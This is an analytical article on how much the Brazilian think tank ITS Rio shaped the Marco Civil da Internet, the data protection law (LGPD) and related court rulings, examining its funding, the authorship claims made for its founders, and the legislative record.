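# ITS Rio's influence on Brazilian technology and AI law

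## ITS Rio, the influence credited to it, and how to test that credit

The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is a Brazilian non-profit think tank that studies how digital technology affects law and society. It also campaigns for policies that protect privacy, freedom of expression and access to knowledge, which its website describes as part of its mission. Its founders helped draft the Marco Civil da Internet, the April 2014 law that sets rights and duties for internet use in Brazil. The institute has since sent written comments to officials and legislators working on the 2018 general data protection law (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, LGPD) and on bills to regulate artificial intelligence. Admirers credit its directors with shaping the country's internet law as a whole. Whether the directors deserve that credit depends on what they asked for, when they asked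 for it, and what the final laws included.

### Founding, people and work

Law professors Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza and Sérgio Branco founded the institute in 2013. Lemos gives that year in ITS Rio's *Relatório Anual 2016*, and outside evidence agrees. The founders came from the Center for Technology and Society at the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (CTS-FGV), which Lemos had set up in 2003. BBC Brasil (2013) still introduced Lemos as the center's coordinator in late June 2013. Branco taught at the law school from 2006 to 2013, according to the University of Geneva's short biography, *Sérgio Branco*. The institute held its first public debate in December 2013.

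In the 2016 report, Souza counts seven years from the first idea for the Marco Civil to the finished law, which puts the start around 2007. ITS Rio existed for at most the last sixteen months of that period. Any work the founders did on the early drafts was as FGV staff, so the institute itself can claim a part only in the final stage. In March 2014, six weeks before the law took its final form, it hosted a debate on the bill with Alessandro Molon, the deputy in charge of the text in the lower house.

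Lemos is the founder best known abroad. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Ronaldo Lemos* describes him as the current Chief Science Officer, a professor at Columbia University and a former board member of the Mozilla Foundation. Souza teaches civil and digital law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro. Fabro Steibel, often named alongside the founders, was on the staff by 2015 and later became executive director. The institute's US tax filing for 2024, which Grantable's *Instituto De Tecnologia E Sociedade* reproduces in part, lists Souza, Branco and Celina Bottino as statutory directors.

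Much of the institute's work is unrelated to lobbying for particular clauses. It sells online courses, hosts foreign research fellows and holds free debates on its terrace in Rio, where it had held 21 by the end of 2015. That year it also launched Mudamos, a website for public discussion of policy, and it helped the state of Rio Grande do Sul write the privacy terms for a single citizen login. Its recent publications include a design for a Brazilian AI safety institute and a study of what Brazil could learn from the European Union about regulating AI.

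Some of ITS Rio's work aims to influence laws and regulations, and is documented. By early 2016 the institute had published comments on a draft data protection bill, comments on the decree that would implement the Marco Civil, and a technical note on three bills in Congress. In June 2015 it joined Access Now, an international digital rights group, in filing an opinion with the telecoms regulator Anatel against a plan to cut off mobile phones that lacked official approval. Anatel replied that it was still studying the matter and would warn users before acting. ITS Rio credits the filing with making Anatel state a position. That seems fair, but the reply does not show that the filing changed any rules.

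### Who gives the credit

Ashoka, an international network that selects and supports social entrepreneurs, gives the most generous account. In its profile of Lemos, it first says that he led the creation of the Marco Civil and, a few paragraphs later, that he created it. It also says that Congress approved the text "exactly the way it was collaboratively written" in an online consultation. That is hard to reconcile with the long and complex political negotiation, with "necessary compromises", that Ashoka describes between the consultation and the vote.

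Ashoka also has an interest in Lemos's reputation, since he is one of its fellows. Its profile doesn't clearly separate his work from the institute's. It appears to credit ITS Rio with research on *lan houses*, the cheap internet cafés of poor neighbourhoods, that uses figures for 2009, four years before the institute opened.

Other accounts are milder, though several also come from sources close to the institute. RightsCon's *Ronaldo Lemos*, a conference biography of a type speakers usually supply themselves, describes him as one of the law's creators. Columbia Global Centers' *ITS*, a page from Columbia University's network of overseas offices, mentions relevant impacts on public policy but no law. Its wording is close to that of the institute's own website, including the phrase "multi-institutional hub". The page is barely an outside opinion, since Columbia Global Centers is on the institute's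 list of funders and partners and Lemos teaches at the university.

The press has no such tie. Minozzo (2016), in the newspaper *Zero Hora*, called Lemos one of the fathers of the Marco Civil after he had led a collaborative effort for seven years. She gave no source for the description, which precedes an interview with him. It is good evidence of his reputation in 2016 but weak evidence of who wrote which parts of the law.

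The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, signed a cooperation agreement with ITS Rio (*Termo de Cooperação Técnica Nº 164/2021*, 2021) through its president, Luiz Fux, who then also presided over the supreme court. In 2024, officials at the state film agency justified hiring ITS Rio to train staff by describing it as a recognised specialist. Their paper, on gov.br, cites the dozens of training events listed on the institute's website. Officials evidently trust the institute's expertise and give it access, but none of these accounts, friendly or neutral, traces any article of law to a request by the institute.

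Souza claims less for the founders than most others do on their behalf. He wrote in the 2016 report that the Marco Civil has no author, because it came out of many voices, but that the founders belong to the group that conceived it. His claim is more plausible, and also much harder to refute.

### Money and independence

The 2016 report names forty "funders and partners" in a single alphabetical list, without amounts. The list includes Google Brasil, Facebook and the online marketplace Mercado Livre, as well as the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Lemann Foundation, the World Bank and several universities. Because it mixes donors with collaborators, a reader cannot tell whether Google paid for research or co-hosted an event. The list also includes the cryptocurrency exchange Mercado Bitcoin, and during the same period the institute ran a project to explain Bitcoin to the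 public. IRIS, a comparable institute in Belo Horizonte, gives more detail, stating which project TikTok, Meta or WhatsApp paid for and in which years.

Firm figures on ITS Rio's funding come mostly from other sources. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS)* records two grants from Luminate, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar: $575,000 in 2017 and $900,000 in 2019. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* lists a grant of $167,900 from the foundation, running from September 2023 to June 2025. It was for a debate on "technodiversity", roughly the idea that technology and its rules should reflect local values and cultures. The foundation named AI regulation as one field that often disregards them. Brazil's Congress was working on an AI bill during those years. Tax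 filings compiled by Grantable show that ITS Rio's total revenue was about $2.0 million in 2022, $2.1 million in 2023 and $3.1 million in 2024.

ITS Rio's funding or its directors' other work could influence what it asks for. The well-documented complaint in Brazil is about technology companies' own lobbyists. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) reports on an investigation by the news outlet Núcleo, which counted 75 government-relations professionals working for 15 large technology firms and described repeated success in blocking regulation in Congress. The case for caution about ITS Rio rests on its ties. Its partner list includes companies, and Souza is a partner in a law firm, Rennó Penteado Sampaio, according to RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza*. In 2020 Lemos joined the Oversight Board, which Facebook created, and funds through a trust, to review its decisions on users' posts.

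The institute's positions have sometimes suited such companies. In the interview with Minozzo, Lemos defended the rule that only a judge can decide whether a disputed post is defamatory, and condemned court orders that shut down WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. He gave free speech reasons, arguing that without a judge, a politician could have criticism erased on demand. Civil libertarians with no corporate money say the same, so the overlap with the companies' interest proves little by itself.

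*ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017) describes how ITS Rio seeks to protect its independence. No funder may provide more than 20% of the budget, and supporters may not interfere in projects or results. Courses bring in a growing share of income, board members work unpaid, and an international firm audits the accounts every year. Researchers may also disagree with one another in public.

These safeguards are real but have two gaps. The cap applies to each funder, not to each industry, so three technology companies could together supply 60% of the budget without breaching the cap. The guidelines also do not mention the directors' outside jobs, such as a law practice. In addition, the cap is hard to check from outside. On a budget of $2 million, it would allow each funder $400,000 a year, so Luminate's $900,000 would have had to be spread over three years. The directory gives neither the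 length of that grant nor the institute's 2019 budget.

### How a Brazilian bill becomes law

A member of Congress or the government can introduce a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL, cited by number and year, as in PL 2338/2023). Before the government introduces one, a ministry may publish a draft and invite public comment, though it generally doesn't have to. Ministry staff then edit the draft, and the president sends it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. A senator's bill starts in the Senate.

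The rapporteur is the key figure in each house, the legislator who writes the report on the bill and decides which proposals enter the text. Rapporteurs can recommend small amendments or write a substitute text, a complete rewrite that replaces the earlier version if their colleagues approve it. After one house passes the bill, the other reviews it. If the second house changes the bill, the first votes on those changes.

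The president then has fifteen working days to sign or veto the bill. A partial veto can remove a whole article, paragraph or item, but not individual words. Deputies and senators can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house. Even after the bill becomes law, the supreme court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), can strike a provision down or decide how everyone must read it, sometimes many years later.

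Anyone with a view can therefore argue for it at several stages, to different people. A sentence in the final law may come from a ministry official, a commenter, either rapporteur or a late deal on the floor.

### Three questions about a provision

For any given provision, the credit claimed for ITS Rio comes down to this:

1. Did ITS Rio or its founders ask for it in writing beforehand?
2. Does the final wording match what they asked for?
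3. Did others ask for the same thing, or was there a foreign model that explains the wording equally well?

"Beforehand" has to mean before the first version of the bill that contained the words. A submission that reached the Senate a month before the final vote cannot be the source of a sentence that the Chamber had approved a year earlier, although the institute's support may have helped the text survive.

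A match also has to be fairly specific to count. Nearly every group that writes to Congress about the internet asks it to protect privacy, and nearly every law on the subject does so in some form. A request for a particular duty, on a particular body, with a particular exception, is much less likely to turn up in a law by chance. The test also has to include the suggestions that failed. An institute that submits thirty suggestions will probably see a few of them in the final text even if no legislator read them, and a list of only those successes would look like influence.

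Even a close, well-timed match between a proposal and a law can mislead, because both may follow a third text. If ITS Rio asks for a right that European law already contains and Congress then enacts it, legislators may have taken it from ITS Rio, from European law directly, or from another group that had read the same European text. In a consultation on the future of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which coordinates internet governance in the country, ITS Rio told the committee that its proposal broadly followed a model other organisations had already put forward in the same consultation. Had the committee adopted that model, the result would have matched ITS Rio's request even though the idea came from others. A match provides the strongest evidence of influence when the wording is unusual and nobody else had proposed it.

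The test covers only written documents, so it misses influence exercised in conversation. A director may persuade a rapporteur in private, or talk an official out of a bad clause that then never appears in any draft. Britto (2026), herself a researcher at ITS Rio, points out that Brazil has no law requiring lobbyists to disclose their work, so it lacks the data that researchers in Europe use to measure the influence of technology companies. The same gap hides the influence of think tanks. A provision that fails the test may therefore still owe something to the institute, but people who were not part of those conversations cannot tell.

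The test needs a small adjustment for joint drafting. The founders worked on the first text of the Marco Civil with the Ministry of Justice, so they had no need to submit a request. For that law, the test has to use the early drafts and the founders' earlier writings instead.

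## The Marco Civil da Internet: drafting a law with the government

### A criminal bill and the call for a civil one

The Marco Civil began as an answer to a bill on computer crime. In 2006 Senator Eduardo Azeredo rewrote a 1999 bill so broadly that it covered many things people did online every day. According to *Princípios, garantias, direitos e deveres para o uso da Internet no Brasil*, Almeida's 2017 master's dissertation on civil society's part in the law, Azeredo's version would have made users identify themselves before connecting and penalised companies that did not keep connection records for at least five years. People could also have gone to prison for up to four years for unlocking a mobile phone or copying songs from an iPod back to a computer, Lemos writes in *Understanding Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (2015), which he edited for ITS Rio with Souza and their colleague Mario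 Viola.

Lemos objected to the bill in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* on 22 May 2007. He argued that developed countries had set civil rules for users and companies before defining crimes, and that Brazil should do the same. He called for a "civil" regulatory framework, a *marco civil*, and says that nobody had used the term in public before. The article is the best evidence for calling him the law's originator, since it appeared two years before the government began a consultation. But in the passage that Almeida quotes, Lemos asks for clear responsibilities without saying what they should be, so the passage supports crediting him with the name and the idea but not with any particular clause.

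Other people led the popular campaign against Azeredo's bill. Sérgio Amadeu, a sociologist and free-software activist, and André Lemos, a communications professor in Bahia, organised an online petition that gathered more than 100,000 signatures in under thirty days. Opponents called the bill the "digital AI-5", after the military regime's harshest decree. In June 2009 activists at a free-software forum in Porto Alegre held up a banner asking President Lula to veto it. Amadeu told Almeida that Lula doubted Congress would ever pass such a bill, and that Lula then instructed his justice minister, Tarso Genro, to produce an alternative law.

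### The online consultation

The Ministry of Justice ran the consultation with CTS-FGV, where ITS Rio's founders then worked. It opened in October 2009 and continued into the first half of 2010. Lemos writes that his team built and launched the consultation website, but in the same ITS Rio book, Fabro Steibel and Celina Bottino say that the Ministry of Culture created it.

Branco's *Law and internet in Brazil* describes two stages of public consultation. In the first, the ministry posted short texts on subjects such as privacy, net neutrality and intermediary liability (the rules on when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post). Anyone could comment on any paragraph and read other people's comments. The ministry then compiled the comments and drafted a bill. In the second stage, people commented on the draft article by article.

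Steibel and Bottino count about 275 participants and more than 1,500 comments. Molon (2015), in *A legislação e a internet*, gives 2,300 contributions over several consultations. By either count, few people took part for a national law, and they were probably experts. Telecoms companies, police bodies and internet firms had to argue their case where campaigners could read it, which was unusual in Brazil.

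### Congress, Snowden and the vote

The government sent the bill to Congress on 24 August 2011, and Alessandro Molon became its rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies in 2012. He held seven hearings and seminars with 62 speakers, then put a revised text on the Chamber's website, where it drew 2,215 comments and 140 proposed changes.

The Chamber still postponed the vote more than twenty times. Branco blames the economic interests at stake, especially over net neutrality and liability. Beatriz Barbosa of Intervozes, a media-rights group that lobbied for the bill, told Almeida that some of the bargaining had nothing to do with the text. Parties such as the PMDB, a member of the governing coalition, wanted ministries in return for their votes.

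In July 2013 the newspaper *O Globo* reported that the US National Security Agency had monitored millions of Brazilian emails and calls, citing documents leaked by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. A television report in September named President Dilma Rousseff as a target. On 11 September she placed the bill under constitutional urgency, a procedure that blocks other business in the Chamber if deputies have not voted within 45 days. The Chamber passed the bill on 25 March 2014. The Senate received more than 40 requests for amendments, accepted none of the major ones and passed the bill on 22 April. Rousseff signed it the next day at NETmundial, an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo.

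Lemos himself calls the bill the government's most feasible response to Snowden's disclosures. Those disclosures and the president's order explain the bill's timing far better than anything the founders did. Anything ITS Rio did for the bill in its own name happened during this final period.

### Rival claims to authorship

Lemos traces the law to his 2007 article and says that in 2008 the ministry asked the group of professors he led to create an open process for drafting the bill. Molon traces it to the Porto Alegre forum in 2009, where activists led by Marcelo Branco and Sérgio Amadeu asked Lula for a civil law of the internet. Molon says Lula gave the job to the ministry, which worked on the text with CTS-FGV. Steibel and Bottino, both of ITS Rio, say Lemos proposed a discussion of internet rights in May 2009, with the ministry's support, but that Lula's speech a month later opened the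 way for the partnership.

These accounts disagree more about dates than about substance. A professor may well have come up with the idea and had the ministry's attention while activists secured the president's backing. Who drafted the law is harder to establish. Lemos says that the principles his team proposed became articles, but not who turned them into legal text. Branco, his co-founder, attributes both the discussion texts and the draft bill to the ministry.

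A brief that ITS Rio (2016) filed with the supreme court supports Branco. In it, the institute says that its founders helped conceive the law and that the ministry invited them as experts to help analyse comments from the consultation on the draft. The institute was trying to convince the court of its expertise, so it had good reason to mention drafting if the founders had done it. The ministry's officials probably have the stronger claim to the first text, and Molon to the version that Congress approved. In his preface to the ITS Rio book, Molon also credits the "many hands and clicks" of the public.

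Almeida's dissertation gives more weight to the campaigners. She describes how consumer, free-speech and digital-inclusion groups lobbied deputies and ran a joint campaign, Marco Civil Já, to explain the bill to people who had never thought about it. Barbosa told her that activists also courted the opposition parties, which were inclined to vote the bill down just to defeat the government, and that in the end only one party in the Chamber told its deputies to vote against it.

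Almeida wrote the dissertation at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, where Lemos and Souza teach law, though she studied in the communications faculty. This connection doesn't seem to have biased her account in their favour. She interviewed Amadeu, several campaigners and a manager at CTS-FGV, but none of ITS Rio's founders, and different interviewees might have led her to a different emphasis. She also treats CTS-FGV and ITS Rio as one institution, so her work is a poor guide to what ITS Rio did in its own name.

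### Article 19, from first draft to final rule

Before 2014, Brazilian courts disagreed about when a website should be liable for a user's post. In 2006, the model Daniella Cicarelli sued over a video of her and her boyfriend on a Spanish beach. A São Paulo court ordered the five companies that ran Brazil's main internet links to block the video, and two of them blocked all of YouTube for about five million people. Molon also describes a less visible problem, in which someone who disliked a critical comment could email the site and threaten to sue. The site would delete the comment, lawful or not, because a lawsuit might cost more than the comment was worth.

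The first rule proposed for the Marco Civil was notice and takedown, according to Branco. Under such a rule, a platform that receives a complaint risks liability unless it removes the material. The drafters took the idea from American law. Civil society groups objected that platforms would remove anything controversial without looking at it, which would amount to private censorship. The drafters then replaced the complaint with a court order.

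Article 19 of the final law makes a platform liable for a user's post only if it fails to obey a specific court order to remove it. The order must identify the material clearly enough for the platform to find it. To help victims get posts removed faster, the law lets them bring cases about honour, reputation or personality rights in the small claims courts, and lets judges order removal before the final judgment. Platforms can still delete posts under their own rules without waiting for an order because, as Souza stresses, the article only governs when they must pay damages.

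Before the bill existed, the founders asked for limits on intermediary liability, which Lemos lists among the principles proposed at the start of the consultation. But notice and takedown also limits liability, so the request doesn't show that they wanted the rule Congress passed. Article 19 is distinctive because it requires a court order, and Branco credits that requirement to critics of the first draft. The founders may have been among those critics, but he doesn't say so. Branco is unlikely to be boasting, since his account means that a project his own team helped run began with notice and takedown, which was later dropped.

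Foreign law explains only part of Article 19's wording. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who compares Brazil with North America in the book edited by Souza and colleagues, finds the article very similar to Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields platforms from most liability for users' content. Unlike Section 230, Article 19 makes platforms liable once they disobey a court order. Souza notes that the article also broke with a decade of Brazilian court decisions, especially from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of ordinary federal law.

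The change in the trigger for platform liability, from a complaint to a court order, is good evidence that the consultation mattered. ITS Rio's founders can claim credit for helping to create a process in which outsiders could overturn a draft, which is different from having written or requested Article 19.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality requires the companies that carry internet traffic to treat all data equally, whatever its content, sender or destination. According to Molon, connection providers wanted to sell faster delivery to websites that could pay, and to charge users separately for different kinds of service. Article 9 forbids this, with exceptions only for technical needs and emergency services. It leaves the details to a presidential decree, issued after consultation with CGI.br and Anatel.

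Lemos says his team included net neutrality in the list of principles it put to the public, so the founders asked for it early, and the law matches their request. But neutrality had other supporters and might have survived without the founders, which weakens the case for their influence. Steibel and Bottino report that civil society and the executive supported it in the consultation, while telecoms companies, law enforcement and global internet companies opposed it. Rousseff then made it one of her five principles for the internet in a speech to the United Nations after the Snowden disclosures.

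### Where the founders gave ground

The law requires connection providers to keep one year of records showing when users go online, and commercial websites and apps to keep six months of access records. Privacy was one of the founders' principles, and blanket retention is hard to reconcile with it. Police already obtained such records through unpublished agreements with providers, Lemos writes, and Azeredo's bill would have required five years of retention. Lemos defends the shorter periods as an improvement on both, but Viola, who coordinated ITS Rio's privacy research, wrote that the retention rules raised a series of concerns. As a concession to privacy advocates, the law bars connection providers from recording which sites their customers visit and requires a court order before either kind of company hands over its logs.

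Radio and television broadcasters obtained the copyright exception in Article 19, which leaves copyright to a separate law. They wanted to keep sending removal notices directly to platforms without waiting for a judge. The Ministry of Culture was preparing a copyright reform at the time, and Branco says that leaving the question to that reform seemed right, but it never reached Congress. The text also requires any future copyright rule to respect freedom of expression, which offered the founders' side some reassurance, but no such rule has been enacted.

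Article 21 exempts intimate images from the court-order rule. If the person shown in a sexual image, or their legal representative, asks a platform to remove it, the platform must act promptly or become liable. Legislators added the article in one of the last rounds of editing, after two teenage girls whose intimate videos had circulated online killed themselves. Souza notes that several members of Congress cited those deaths as the reason. Neither he nor Branco treats the article as a defeat, and Branco defends it, arguing that human dignity is at stake and not just money.

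After the Snowden disclosures, the government also wanted the power to make internet companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but it dropped the idea before the Chamber voted. The final law only encourages data centres in the country, and it applies Brazilian law to data collected there wherever a company stores it. The government's decision to drop the storage requirement isn't evidence for or against the founders' influence without a statement from them dated before the vote.

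### The 2016 decree and the blocking of WhatsApp

The law left important details to a decree, and ITS Rio could act in its own name from the start of that process. The Ministry of Justice held an online consultation from January to April 2015, which received 1,843 contributions, and then a second round. ITS Rio sent comments. Rousseff signed the decree in May 2016, just before the Senate suspended her from office. The decree defined the exceptions to net neutrality, set security standards for stored data and divided enforcement among several public bodies.

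There was less room for influence than in 2009 because a decree can explain how to apply a law but cannot change it, as Lemos noted during the consultation. The large number of contributions also makes ITS Rio's influence hard to identify. Many others asked for narrow exceptions to neutrality, so even if ITS Rio did too, only an unusual phrase or mechanism that first appeared in its comments would distinguish its contribution.

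ITS Rio also defended the law in court after judges used it to shut down WhatsApp across the country. The judges had relied on the article that lets them suspend a company's activities for breaching its privacy duties. In a 2016 brief, the institute asked the supreme court to uphold the article but rule that it did not allow such shutdowns. It argued that Congress had written the sanctions to protect users' data, so judges could not use them to cut off a service on which millions depended. The institute had also helped organise a campaign that collected more than 220,000 signatures against such blocks.

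### The supreme court rewrites the liability rule

Article 19 remained in its original form for eleven years. The challenge came through two appeals, one about a teacher who had won damages over an online community. The platform argued that it owed her nothing because it had deleted the community once a judge ordered it to.

ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023) is an unofficial transcript of the second day of the STF's public hearing in March 2023. Marcelo Guedes Nunes, president of the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association, which studies courts statistically, presented the best evidence in the article's favour. His team examined more than 9,000 lawsuits in five states between 2009 and 2019. After the Marco Civil took effect, the rapid growth in lawsuits slowed to roughly the pace of social media's growth. The median time to judgment fell from three years to one year and one month, and the share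 of claims that identified specific content rose from 70% to 80%.

Those figures suggest that a clear rule made litigation more orderly. They are weaker evidence about whether victims were better off, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. When Justice Dias Toffoli asked whether the exceptions for pornography and copyright had contributed to the change, Nunes said that the study had not separated their effects. Miguel Novaes, a lawyer for the Workers' Party, raised a different objection, based on the 2018 and 2022 elections. He said that platforms obeyed court orders, but that the law let them wait for an order while false stories spread.

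Souza had already defended the article in the 2015 book. He wrote that whether a post is illegal is often a matter of judgment, and that a company that fears damages will remove too much. Lemos gave a similar defence of judges in his 2016 interview with *Zero Hora*. The directors published these reasons well before the ruling, not as pleadings in the case.

On 26 June 2025, the court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, according to the STF's summary of the judgment, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. The court found that the general rule gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Luiz Fux, one of the two rapporteurs, had signed the 2021 cooperation agreement with ITS Rio, but good relations with the institute did not prevent this outcome.

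Thirteen requests for clarification followed, and the court settled them on 17 June 2026. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford University's database of intermediary liability law, sets out the regime that resulted:

- For most illegal content, a platform is liable if it leaves the material up after a private complaint. It can escape liability by showing that, after a careful review, it had reasonable doubt that the content was illegal.
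- For attacks on a person's honour, the court-order rule still applies. It also still covers private messages, personal emails and closed video meetings.
- For illegal content in paid advertisements or posts spread by artificial means, the court presumes that the platform is at fault even without a complaint. The platform can rebut this by proving that it acted promptly.
- For a closed list of grave content, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and incitement to discrimination, liability depends on a systemic failure to prevent mass circulation. A single post is not enough.

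Online marketplaces answer under consumer law. Platforms must also run complaint systems, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil.

The general rule is now close to the notice and takedown system that civil society rejected in 2010, with the added defence of reasonable doubt. The founders' argument survived best in defamation cases, where a platform can still wait for a judge's ruling before removing content. Lemos had made the argument about such cases in 2016.

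*STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie on the June 2026 decision, identifies several questions the court left open, including the deadline for removing content and the detailed requirements for a valid complaint. The court made platforms jointly liable with the author of a post when they wrongly ignore a complaint, and gave them 60 days to implement the duties on grave content. The rest of the ruling applies from 5 August 2025.

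The decision is final, and Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court confirms online platforms can be held liable for user-generated content* (2026) reports that it should guide pending cases across the country. The court confirmed that the executive may regulate how platforms carry out their new duties, and the government had already issued two decrees on the subject that year. The judges also called on Congress to write a new law. Congress had not amended Article 19 when they closed the case in June 2026, and their rule applies until it does.

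## The data protection law (LGPD) and its regulator: written submissions

The LGPD sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may use information about people. The Ministry of Justice began consulting on a draft in 2010, and Congress passed the law in 2018. ITS Rio existed for more than half of that time, so it could make requests in its own name years before the final vote, which it could not do with the Marco Civil.

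### Two consultations on a draft

The ministry opened the first consultation on a blog in November 2010 and collected about 800 comments in five months. According to *Principais inovações da nova versão do Anteprojeto de Lei* (Monteiro and Bioni, 2015), the first draft already contained a definition of personal data, general principles and a set of rights for the people concerned. ITS Rio can't be the source of these provisions, because they predate the institute.

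In October 2014 officials said the draft needed revising because Congress had since passed several related laws, including the Marco Civil. The second consultation ran from January to July 2015 on the ministry's website, alongside the one on the Marco Civil decree. People could comment on individual articles or by theme, or send a PDF.

For a political science thesis, *O Poder Executivo está online* (2016), Luciano analysed 933 comments that 207 participants had left on the articles. Nineteen participants wrote 56% of the comments. Only nine organisations commented this way, including associations of electronics, software and insurance companies, but they averaged almost 33 comments each, compared with about three per individual. Luciano also cites the research centre InternetLab's study of the consultation, which found the contributions so technical that they limited the debate to specialists.

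The ministry presented a revised draft in October 2015. Consent became one of nine legal grounds for using personal data. Another was "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data for its own reasonable purposes without asking permission, within limits. The January version had treated it as an exception. The new text also excluded anonymised data, meaning data stripped of identifying details, and proposed an independent supervisory body. Its opening articles (*Anteprojeto de Lei*, 2015) based the law partly on "informational self-determination", roughly the idea that people should control what happens to information about them.

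CGI.br and the Federal University of Minas Gerais helped the ministry analyse the contributions, as ITS Rio's founders had for the Marco Civil.

### Rival bills and the 2018 vote

Congress already had its own bills. In the Chamber, Deputy Milton Monti had introduced PL 4060/2012, which created no regulator. It relied on penalties from the consumer code and let industry bodies set up self-regulatory councils. In the Senate, Aloysio Nunes Ferreira examined three bills together in the Senado Federal's *Parecer* (2015). One came from the Senate's inquiry into foreign espionage after the Snowden disclosures.

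Rousseff's government sent its own draft to Congress on 11 May 2016, where it became PL 5276/2016. The Chamber attached it to Monti's bill and set up a special committee with Orlando Silva as rapporteur. Santos (2021), in *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD)*, counts twelve Chamber hearings on the subject from August 2015, with speakers from 32 interest groups. One campaigner told Santos that, outside the public hearings, her organisation had also written technical notes, sought meetings and suggested amendments, and that the rapporteur had called several groups together before he presented his report.

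The stronger version of the data protection law was under threat in the Senate. A CGI.br record of a 2017 panel describes a substitute text by Senator Ricardo Ferraço that put important rights at risk. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, was campaigning for a data protection law at the time.

The Chamber passed Silva's substitute text on 29 May 2018, four days after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The Senate approved it on 10 July, and President Michel Temer signed it on 14 August.

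### The vetoes and the creation of the ANPD

*A gênese do direito à proteção de dados brasileiro* (2019) notes that Temer vetoed important parts of the law. These included the articles that created the data protection authority, the ANPD. Under the constitution, only the president can propose new executive bodies, but Congress had added this one itself. In December 2018 Temer created the authority inside the presidency through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but needs approval from Congress. Congress approved the measure in 2019.

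The ANPD only began work in November 2020, two months after most of the law took effect. In 2022 it left the presidency and gained formal autonomy. By December 2025 its name had changed from "authority" to "agency". That month, a research group wrote to it in Data Privacy Brasil's *Consulta Pública* (2025) about data sharing between public bodies.

### Who usually gets the credit

Danilo Doneda, a law professor, has the strongest claim to personal credit for the government's text. He represented the justice minister at a 2014 Senado Federal hearing on one of the rival bills, and he presented the revised draft in October 2015 as a consultant to the ministry's consumer secretariat. Juliana Pereira, who ran the secretariat during the second consultation, oversaw the draft that became PL 5276. Silva has a claim similar to Doneda's for the version that Congress passed.

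Bruno Bioni, one of the two lawyers who compared the drafts, also commented in the 2015 consultation under his own name. He later represented Data Privacy Brasil on the ANPD's advisory council. *Memória da LGPD*, which Data Privacy Brasil produced, is the main oral history of the law. It draws on 18 interviews and traces the debate back ten years before the vote, through government, universities, companies and civil society. People who took part in the debate produced it, so it may favour their own circle, but its description of many contributors fits the consultation records.

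ITS Rio was one of those contributors. It had published comments on a draft data protection bill by early 2016, and Souza addressed the Chamber's special committee. Neither role is comparable to Doneda's or Silva's. The institute's founders had partnered with the ministry on the Marco Civil through CTS-FGV, but the institute had no similar partnership on the data protection law.

### Looking for ITS Rio's requests in the law

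No specific request by ITS Rio can be matched to an article of the LGPD. Luciano lists everyone who commented on the articles in 2015, and neither the institute nor any of its three founders appears. They may still have contributed, because many users gave only a first name or a nickname, and her list leaves out the PDF submissions, which most organised groups preferred.

In the parallel consultation on the Marco Civil decree, ITS Rio's *Regulamentação do Marco Civil da Internet* (2015) focused on a single article and made the argument against app shutdowns that the institute later took to the supreme court. The institute is not known to have made an equally precise request on the data protection bill.

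Santos compared statements from the Chamber hearings with the final law and concluded that civil society had real influence. He doesn't name the speakers, so none of his matches show that ITS Rio had influence. Some are weak evidence of anyone's influence. For example, one speaker said that both main bills defined sensitive data well, and Santos lists this as a proposal that legislators accepted, although the speaker was praising wording already in the bills.

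**Consent.** Souza's slides for the committee, *Dados Pessoais*, quote the Marco Civil's rule that consent must be express and separate from the other terms of a contract. They also cover internet-connected toys and data sharing in three Brazilian cities, but their text proposes no wording for the bill. The LGPD requires consent to be free, informed and unambiguous, and requires a written consent clause to be separate from the rest of the contract.

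The second requirement resembles the rule Souza quoted, but legislators could have taken it directly from the Marco Civil. The slides came too late to be the source of "free and unambiguous", since they cite a law from 2016 and the phrase was in the ministry's draft by October 2015. His talk may have helped the wording survive. According to Pereira, contributors to the 2015 consultation had also broadly agreed on "unambiguous".

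The clearest known request on anonymised data came from Facebook. Its note to the special committee, *PL 5276/2016 (proteção de dados)*, asked for a narrower definition of personal data and a clear exclusion for anonymised data. Facebook did not get the narrower definition, since the law covers anyone who is "identified or identifiable". The law does exclude anonymised data, unless someone can reverse the process with reasonable effort, but the ministry had adopted that exclusion before the bill reached Congress. Facebook's note therefore cannot be the source of the exclusion, even though the law partly matches its request. The same would be true of a note from ITS Rio at that stage.

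An academic at the hearings wanted a regulator outside government, with members from different sectors, as at CGI.br. Santos treats this proposal as largely accepted, but the authority Temer created sat inside the presidency, close to the opposite of what the academic wanted. Mixed membership survived only in the advisory council, whose 23 members come from government, business, universities and civil society. The ministry's October 2015 draft had already proposed a national council, so even that part has an earlier source.

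The most detailed match in Santos's thesis concerns sending data abroad. A speaker asked for standard contract clauses, global corporate rules, seals, certificates and codes of conduct, and Article 33 of the LGPD lists all of them. The GDPR contains nearly the same list, so the match is not strong evidence of influence. European law was the main foreign model for the LGPD and is a plausible source for many provisions that several Brazilian groups could claim credit for.

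### Submissions to the regulator

The law left many details to the regulator, the ANPD, which gave outside groups a second chance to influence the rules. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *LGPD em movimento* (2022), the authority published its regulatory agenda as soon as it started work and then began a series of consultations and hearings. At this stage it is easier to check whether a request had any effect, because the authority publishes a draft rule first and anyone can compare it with the final one.

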